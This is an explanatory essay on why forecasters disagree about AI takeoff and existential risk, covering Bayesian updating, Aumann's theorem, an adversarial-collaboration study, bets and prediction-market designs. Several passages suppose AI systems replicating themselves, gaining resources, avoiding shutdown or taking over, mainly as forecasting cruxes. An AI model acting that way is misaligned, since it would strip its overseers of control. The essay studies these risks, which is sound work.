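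Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered games, then language, then mathematical reasoning, and that perhaps only one or two such fields remained. Erdil replied that computing power had grown by nine orders of magnitude in the decade when AI mastered those three, or about three orders per field. If developers could add only three more by 2030, AI might master one more field, and it might not be the one that matters for most jobs. He also suspected that new obstacles would keep appearing. The data do not settle how many fields remain, because that depends on how one divides up human ability.

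They also disagreed about the failures of the AI systems of the time. In one test Erdil described, a password is hidden in one of ten files, opening a file costs $1, and finding the password earns $3. A sensible player refuses to play, because finding the password costs more than $5 on average. Language models played anyway. Erdil thought this showed a deep lack of ordinary judgment in systems that could solve very hard mathematics problems. Barnett had seen AI systems get stuck in similar ways and thought developers might fix the problem within a few years.

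Erdil had already cut his estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from about 40 years to about 30, because AI's mathematical ability and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. Barnett asked why he did not cut it further. A forecaster who can predict that future evidence will keep shortening his timeline should shorten it now. Erdil did not predict this, because he saw no comparable trend in the everyday abilities he thought most important.

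### What happens when both people update

Suppose that one person gives a fast takeoff an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. In odds, these are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. Now something happens that both consider three times as probable if a fast takeoff is coming. Each multiplies their odds by 3:

4 × 3 = 12, or 92%

¼ × 3 = ¾, or 43%

Both people have moved in the same direction, and neither has made a mistake. The first person's odds are still 16 times the second's, as they were before the evidence. Shared evidence can bring their probabilities together only if there is a lot of it. Four independent results of this strength would take the second person to 95%, but reaching 95% would take 46 results if each had a Bayes factor of only 1.1.

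They may also disagree about the Bayes factor. Suppose an AI system wins a mathematics contest but still can't run a small shop. The first person thinks this combination has a 40% chance if a fast takeoff is coming and a 20% chance if it is not, which gives a factor of 2. The second also says 40% for a fast takeoff but 50% otherwise, a factor of 0.8, because they expect slow, uneven progress to produce brilliant results in narrow fields. Although they agree about what happened, the first person's odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the second's fall to 1 to 5, or 17%.

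People who publish only their overall probabilities can't tell whether they differ in their priors or in how they read the evidence. If they state both conditional probabilities before the result is known, they can at least find out which.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same priors cannot disagree about the probability of an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never share it. Common knowledge is a strict condition. Each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

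Suppose Ann and Ben start with the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Ann now gives an event a probability of 70% and Ben gives it 40%. Then there is a set of possible situations, *M*, that both know they are in, both know the other knows they are in, and so on at every level. Whatever Ann might have learned privately within *M*, she would still say 70%, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. Averaging over everything she might have learned therefore gives the event a probability of 70% given *M*. The same reasoning applied to Ben gives 40%. But because they started with the same prior, the event can have only one probability given *M*, so their figures cannot differ.

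The theorem works because an honest person's opinion is evidence. Yudkowsky illustrated this during the 2008 debate with a coin that has already landed. One person has seen evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1 and announces an 80% chance of heads. The other combines this with their own evidence and announces 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Since 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, the first person can work out that the other's evidence favoured tails by 12 to 1, and should now say 25% too.

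In the LessWrong Wiki's informal version, people who are honest, and believe each other to be honest, should quickly reach agreement. This leaves out the most important condition, which is that they share a prior. A shared prior is a demanding assumption, and the two people in the example with 80% and 20% did not have one.

In a paper on whether disagreements are honest, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson suggested that people typically disagree because each assumes, before considering the evidence, that he reasons better than others. Yet people criticise the same bias in others. They concluded that most disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break rules of reasoning they claim to accept, often without noticing.

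Hanson later asked where different priors could come from. Suppose a man is more optimistic than his sister only because he inherited a gene that she could just as easily have inherited. Which sibling got the gene has nothing to do with the future of AI, so he has no good reason to trust his prior over hers. To keep it, he would have to believe that his prior would have been different only if the facts had been, while hers could vary for no good reason. Hanson therefore argued that people who agree about how their priors arose should have the same priors.

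This is a strong argument against trusting one's temperament, but a weaker one against trusting one's training. Hanson learned economics, and Yudkowsky spent years thinking about how to design minds. Each could say that this taught him something true about the world. If so, they have different evidence, which took them years to acquire.

Two people with the same prior can probably come within ε of each other by exchanging a number of bits of the order of 1/ε², however much each of them knows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved this before he explained Aumann's theorem to school students in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015). To agree within ten percentage points, they would need something like hundreds of bits, multiplied by a factor that depends on how sure they want to be of succeeding. Communication is therefore not the main obstacle. But at each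 step they must work out what every message implies about everything the other might know, and this computation can be far beyond any human being.

### Why neither debater yielded

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew the theorem well and had written about it. Yudkowsky thought it failed in practice because people discount each other's judgment. In his coin example, suppose the first person thinks his evidence favors heads by 4 to 1, after allowing for his own bias. The second person thinks he is still overconfident and counts his evidence as 2 to 1. She then announces a 25% chance of heads, which means her own evidence was 6 to 1 for tails. If he accepts her evidence but keeps his opinion of his own, his odds for heads become 4 to 6, or 40%. She stays at 25%. They know each other's estimates but still disagree because they differ on how far to trust his judgment.

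Yudkowsky noted that people who refuse to yield usually say that the other person's arguments are plainly wrong, or that the other person hasn't understood theirs or is overconfident. Creationists say the same things about scientists, he pointed out. He also warned against treating belief as a bargain in which each side concedes something, since people should change their minds only to make their own beliefs more accurate. He thought arguments ended in "psychoanalysis and noise" once they turned to who was more biased.

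A reader suggested that evolution probably gave people random differences in their priors and in how they reason. If nobody knows how to remove those differences, two people might disagree honestly and reasonably. Hanson answered that a person can always move towards the other's opinion, and that refusing to do so is irrational if it lowers their average accuracy. The reader then asked what the accuracy should be averaged over and how far one should move, which Hanson's rule as stated does not specify.

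Hanson's wider explanation was that people tend to see what is close to them in concrete detail and what is distant in broad outline ("Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias", in *Our Thinking*, a selection of his posts). A debater knows the reasons for his own view in detail and his opponent's only roughly, so his own view looks better supported. If this is right, both men could have felt that they were being fair. Their subject made the problem worse, because the distant future offers few details that could correct a mistaken picture.

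*Say More, Justify Less* gives a simpler reason, using the two men as its example: people struggle to put the real sources of their beliefs into words, and common knowledge of rationality is never close to an accurate assumption, even between people who trust each other. On this view, they were right not to settle the matter by exchanging probabilities and had to exchange reasons instead, which is slower and may not work.

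### Whether equals should split the difference

Philosophers have argued about a related case, in which two people know they are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning. David Christensen imagined two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. They have been right equally often in the past, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become much less confident and neither should assume the other made the mistake. Christensen and Adam Elga concluded more generally that people should give an equal's opinion as much weight as their own.

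Thomas Kelly objected that the equal-weight rule ignores the original evidence. If one friend did the sum correctly, the bill still supports her answer, and the other's mistake should not completely cancel that support. This is hard to apply because both friends feel they did the sum correctly. Another objection is that philosophers disagree about the rule itself, so supporters who apply it to that disagreement should apparently doubt it.

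The restaurant example works because the friends can count how often each of them got past sums right. Long-range track records are poor, and nobody has a comparable count for takeoff. Elga also noticed that in large disputes people rarely regard their opponents as equals, because they disagree about so many connected questions. Yudkowsky thought Hanson misjudged how minds work, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky misjudged how innovation works. Each therefore had what he saw as a reason to trust the other's judgment on this subject less than his own. But those reasons come from the same dispute, so an outsider can't use them to decide between the two.

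Even people who agree to compromise have to decide how to combine their opinions. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds separate evidence that takes them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The average of their opinions is 80%, but their combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or about 94%. The choice of average also matters when opinions are far apart. If one person gives a local explosion a 1% chance and another gives it 90%, the average of the probabilities is about 45%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 23%.

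## Attempts to settle the question without waiting for the outcome

The events in dispute may be decades away, and averaging the forecasts does not show which one is right. Some people have therefore looked for questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change a person's mind. Others have bet on who is right, or paid forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts.

### A joint search for cruxes

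In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what would change their minds. The institute's 2022 tournament had not brought the two sides closer on AI, and critics suspected that participants had hardly engaged with each other's arguments. The new study had 22 participants and covered a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later published it in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

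The organisers chose people who disagreed. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The gap between the groups therefore reflects how the organisers recruited, and is weak evidence of how experts in general are divided.

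Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group in which both tried to summarise the other's view.

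Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all resolve by 2030.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public to the newly released GPT-4. Another moved some probability to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which did not count as a catastrophe. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

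Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Both lists included the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Both also included instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. However, summarising an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding it, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

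Scholars in other fields who have tried this method also seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some did learn from their joint studies the conditions under which each side's theory held. People arguing about 2100 can't run an experiment to test their theories, so they can only agree on what to watch for.

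### What one answer is worth

To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each answer would be expected to improve a person's forecast of catastrophe. They used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a person now gives catastrophe a probability *p* and would change it to *q* after learning an answer. If *q* is right, the expected gain from changing is

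*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of the question is the average of this gain over its possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

In one of the report's examples, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. The person would raise the estimate for catastrophe to 28% if this happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Using base-10 logarithms, the two answers would yield information gains of 0.0080 and 0.0027, or an average of 0.0045 when weighted by their probabilities. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217. The question is therefore worth about 2% as much as the oracle, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

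The researchers also measured how much each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, since a question can be valuable to both and still leave them as far apart as before. Across the 121 such pairs, the best question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Counting a nearly identical ten-minute version, it was the strongest crux for 49 pairs, and no other question was the strongest for more than seven.

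The median pair on this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the report calls Blake and Yael. The table shows their probabilities of catastrophe.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. To get a single figure, the researchers took the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The geometric mean is √(0.176 × 0.460), or 0.285, which is a probability of about 22.2%. The expected gap after 2030 is then

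0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

The best crux in the study would therefore narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, which would leave a gap of 21.48 points. Their figure apparently differs because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Even that one-point narrowing arises only because the compromise over how likely the discovery is gives some weight to Blake's view that it is unlikely. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's probability of 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Yael's own expected forecast has to equal the present one, because anyone who expects to become less worried should already be less worried.

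If each question removed 5.35% of the remaining gap, it would take 13 questions to halve the gap. The questions would also have to be independent, and they probably aren't, since an AI that can evade shutdown is more likely in a world where AI also writes better AI. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the links between cruxes as an open problem. Participants gave forecasts for one event at a time, so nobody knows how they would react to several surprises together.

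### What would move each side

The two groups would come closer mainly if evaluators found none of the abilities, in which case the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. A very low forecast limits how much a person can expect to change it. Someone with consistent forecasts who starts at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise their forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

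The concerned group gave the same discovery a median chance of 25%. If the discovery is made, the Bayes factor will be 25 in favour of the concerned group's forecast. If it is not, the factor will be 99/75, or about 1.3, in favour of the sceptics' forecast. Either result would be much stronger evidence about which group understood AI up to 2030 than about which is right on catastrophe. Some concerned participants said the discovery would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

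Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, by then, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk, though most sceptics would ignore that result.

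Whether the researchers will change their minds is a poor question for settling the dispute. One concerned participant, called Riley in the report, put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Riley would lower that to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. A sceptic, called Claire, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought a change of mind unlikely, so the answer would probably push them further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably assume that people whose reasoning they trusted had seen good new evidence, rather than simply copy their allies.

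Participants sometimes disagreed about which answer would be bad news. One question, set for 2070 rather than 2030, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI well enough to profit from it. An economic boom could therefore settle a large disagreement about growth without resolving the one about danger.

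Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from whether the American economy grew by 4% a year to 2030, or whether the government required testing of AI before release. Poor wording may explain some of these results. For example, both groups cared about instrumental convergence but thought the question's requirement of four peer-reviewed demonstrations was too easy to meet.

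The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Participants first spent about ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast for catastrophe, assuming this happened, was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, below their initial unconditional forecast. They now thought such an event would lower the risk, presumably because it might make people act. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet several lowered them that spring because governments had begun paying attention.

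With eleven people in each group, chance could easily have changed much of the ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the same participants. A few top questions stayed near the top, but most of the others could not be reliably told apart. The study is good evidence that no single question it examined would bring the groups together, but much weaker evidence that no such question exists.

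### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about whether AI would eventually do serious harm than about when. In a survey suggested by a participant, they estimated the probability that at least one of a set of bad outcomes would happen in different periods. The outcomes included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives the median estimate for each period.

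| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's forecasts give a 40% chance of a bad outcome over the whole period, and the sceptics' forecasts give 30%. Many sceptics said their own forecasts were worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

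Part of this agreement comes from counting outcomes milder than extinction. The median forecasts that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were still 12% and 0.02%. The rest of the agreement comes from adding up risk over centuries, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. But the result shows that "sceptic" is a misleading name for people who think AI has a substantial chance of doing enormous harm after 2100.

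The groups also agreed that very capable AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

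Sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might still need people and might be the important ones, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. People might also develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 4%. A reader of the institute's summary objected that the question about displacement was ambiguous, because it might cover people who chose to rely on trustworthy AI advisers or who gradually merged with machines, neither of which has to be a disaster.

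Much of the disagreement came from different views of what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought that large changes usually take time. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and doubted that base rates from ordinary technology applied. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2008. The institute also noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so personality differences may have contributed to the disagreement, though nobody measured them.

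### Question trees and a joint statement

In a related project, the institute asked AI experts to build conditional trees. A tree starts from a distant outcome, such as extinction by 2100, and adds earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each later event separately for each way the earlier ones could turn out. This addresses the problem of linked cruxes, which the adversarial collaboration left open. If a forecaster gives event A a 30% chance, and event B a 50% chance if A happens but only 10% if it doesn't, the chance of both is 15%. Treating the events as independent, and so multiplying A's 30% by B's overall 22%, would give less than 7%.

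The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction. On average, questions from the trees that resolved by 2030 were about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Asking experts what would change their minds therefore seems to produce better questions than choosing them by popularity. But if the popular questions are nearly useless, questions nine times as informative may still be of little use, and the judgments of eight superforecasters cannot establish what would persuade the people most worried about AI.

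Critics and supporters of fast AI timelines can also write down what they agree on. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would spread through society over decades, as electricity did. That November they published a statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

Both sides said that AI would be a normal technology until somebody developed "strong AGI", and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the right goals. They also wanted more transparency from AI companies and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

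According to the statement, much of the dispute is about whether strong AGI will arrive soon, which people can learn by waiting. But the statement gave no probabilities, so it doesn't show how much an unexpected event should change either side's view. The adversarial collaboration also suggests that agreeing on capabilities may not bring the sides much closer on risk. Its two groups expected equally capable AI by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold.

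### Bets on earlier events

A bet makes people state terms, and they lose something if they are wrong. Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected a much smoother takeoff. Christiano thought, for instance, that the world economy would complete a doubling within four years before it first doubled within a single year. They argued at length in 2021 but struggled to find a near-term event on which they clearly differed, since Yudkowsky's theory implied little about the next few years.

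Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually settled on a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Christiano less than 8%, that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal under its time limits. AI systems achieved gold-level results in July 2025. If the stated limits are treated as exact probabilities, that outcome was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, a Bayes factor of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the Bayes factor would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable on AI progress would now give Yudkowsky about a two-thirds chance of being the more reliable.

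The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Neither man had stated how likely a gold medal would be if takeoff were sudden, or if it were gradual. A person could expect fast progress in mathematics and a smooth takeoff, or slow progress and a sudden one. The path to gold was also fairly gradual. In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind had scored one point below the gold threshold, though they took far longer than the contest allows on some problems. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests below 4%, and the gold-level systems of 2025 did not solve that year's hardest problem.

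Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so these bets need a different form. Bryan Caplan, an economist with a long record of winning bets, solved this in a 2017 bet with Yudkowsky by paying him $100 up front. If unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

For Yudkowsky, the bet amounts to a loan that he need not repay if the world ends. The debt doubles over 13 years, which is about 5.5% interest a year after inflation. If he could otherwise borrow $100 at 2%, he would owe about $129 in 2030. On money alone, he should therefore prefer the bet only if he put the chance of the world ending by then above 35%, since at 35% the expected repayment is $200 × 0.65, or about $130.

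The bet is still a poor measure of Yudkowsky's belief. The sum is small, and Yudkowsky said he hoped to exploit Caplan's remarkable ability to win bets, which would make losing the money good news. Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will pay. If Caplan collects in 2030, the result will be evidence against a high risk in the 2020s, but hardly any evidence against a prediction of danger in 2045.

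### Markets that take decades to pay

Hanson has long argued for prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. The price is supposed to show how likely traders think the event is. These markets work poorly for events decades away because traders have to tie up their money for that long.

Suppose a market asks whether a single AI will take over the world within 30 years. A "yes" share costs 15 cents and a "no" share costs 85 cents. A trader who is certain that it will not happen can buy "no" and receive $1 in 30 years. If she instead put the 85 cents in a bond paying 4% a year, she would have

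$0.85 × 1.04³⁰ = $2.76.

She has no reason to buy the share, even though she is sure to win, because "No" would have to fall to about 31 cents before it returned as much as the bond. So the traders who should push an inflated price down will stay away.

The same problem affects people who think the risk is higher than 15%. Fifteen cents invested in the bond would grow to 49 cents, so a trader should buy "yes" only if she gives the event at least a 49% chance. The price could be 15 cents whether everyone thought the event impossible or everyone gave it a 45% chance, so reading it as a 15% forecast could be badly wrong in either direction.

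An exchange could fix much of this by investing the stakes and paying the winner the proceeds. At 4%, each winning share would pay $3.24, and the trader who was certain of "no" would do better than with the bond. But if AI killed everyone, or made everyone so rich that money hardly mattered, a winning "yes" share would be worth little. Its price would therefore be lower than the probability of "yes", however well the exchange invested the money.

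Traders can also sell before the question resolves. Someone who buys "yes" at 15 cents profits if other people become worried next year and the price rises to 30. This gives traders a reason to take part, but they are then betting largely on future opinion.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Other methods use people's opinions in place of the missing outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters and gets a larger reward for a closer prediction. The two groups can't communicate. If forecasters expect the other group to think carefully and find the same evidence, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

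In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes themselves, which is encouraging for questions where good forecasters can find the relevant evidence. In another experiment, separate teams of superforecasters gave similar estimates of how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, which nobody could observe directly. Their agreement shows only that the method is consistent, because the teams could share the same mistake.

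Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put the probability of a catastrophe at 30% but knows that the other group will say 1%. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for answering 1%, so even if she is right, she can earn the money only by hiding what she knows. This matters little when others would find the same reasons and reach a similar forecast, but in the dispute over AI, the two sides already know each other's arguments and weigh them differently.

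Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is a scoring method meant to protect minority views. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel answer "yes" when the typical prediction was 20%. Each "yes" earns log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms, and each "no" earns log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People also earn points for accurately predicting the others' answers.

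The method encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. People who hold a view should expect it to be somewhat more common than others would guess, so giving that view is their best way to find a surprisingly common answer. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about misconduct, 1.7% of those given this incentive to answer honestly admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without it.

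Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to find correct answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more popular than the group predicts, so the method picks it even if most people say yes. Across several sets of questions, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

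This works because some people know the capital and also know why others get it wrong. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether AI will take over. If concern about AI turned out to be surprisingly common, that would show that people had underestimated how many others were worried, but not that the worried were right.

In 2023, Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen designed a self-resolving market, which pays participants without waiting for an outcome. People forecast one at a time, each seeing the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market may close at random. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and most earlier participants earn money for having moved the forecast towards it. Someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% gains if the market closes at 30% and loses if it closes at 10%, whatever eventually happens.

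The last person has seen everyone else's forecasts and may have additional information, so the closing forecast should in theory be the best informed. The designers' case for the method is mathematical, and their proof that it rewards honesty assumes, like the truth serum's, that people start from the same prior. Hanson and Yudkowsky plainly did not. If a market on foom happened to close after a run of forecasts from either man's supporters, it would reward people for agreeing with that man.

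In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, partly to test whether this skill was an early sign of reliable long-range judgment. The tournament allowed a partial test of this, and the people best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

This could mean that people who understand others' reasoning also judge risks better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so participants whose own estimates were close to the typical answer would have predicted it well without special insight. People with unusually high estimates would have done worse, even if they were right about the risk. Participants who were more accurate on the questions that later resolved did not tend to give lower estimates of risk.
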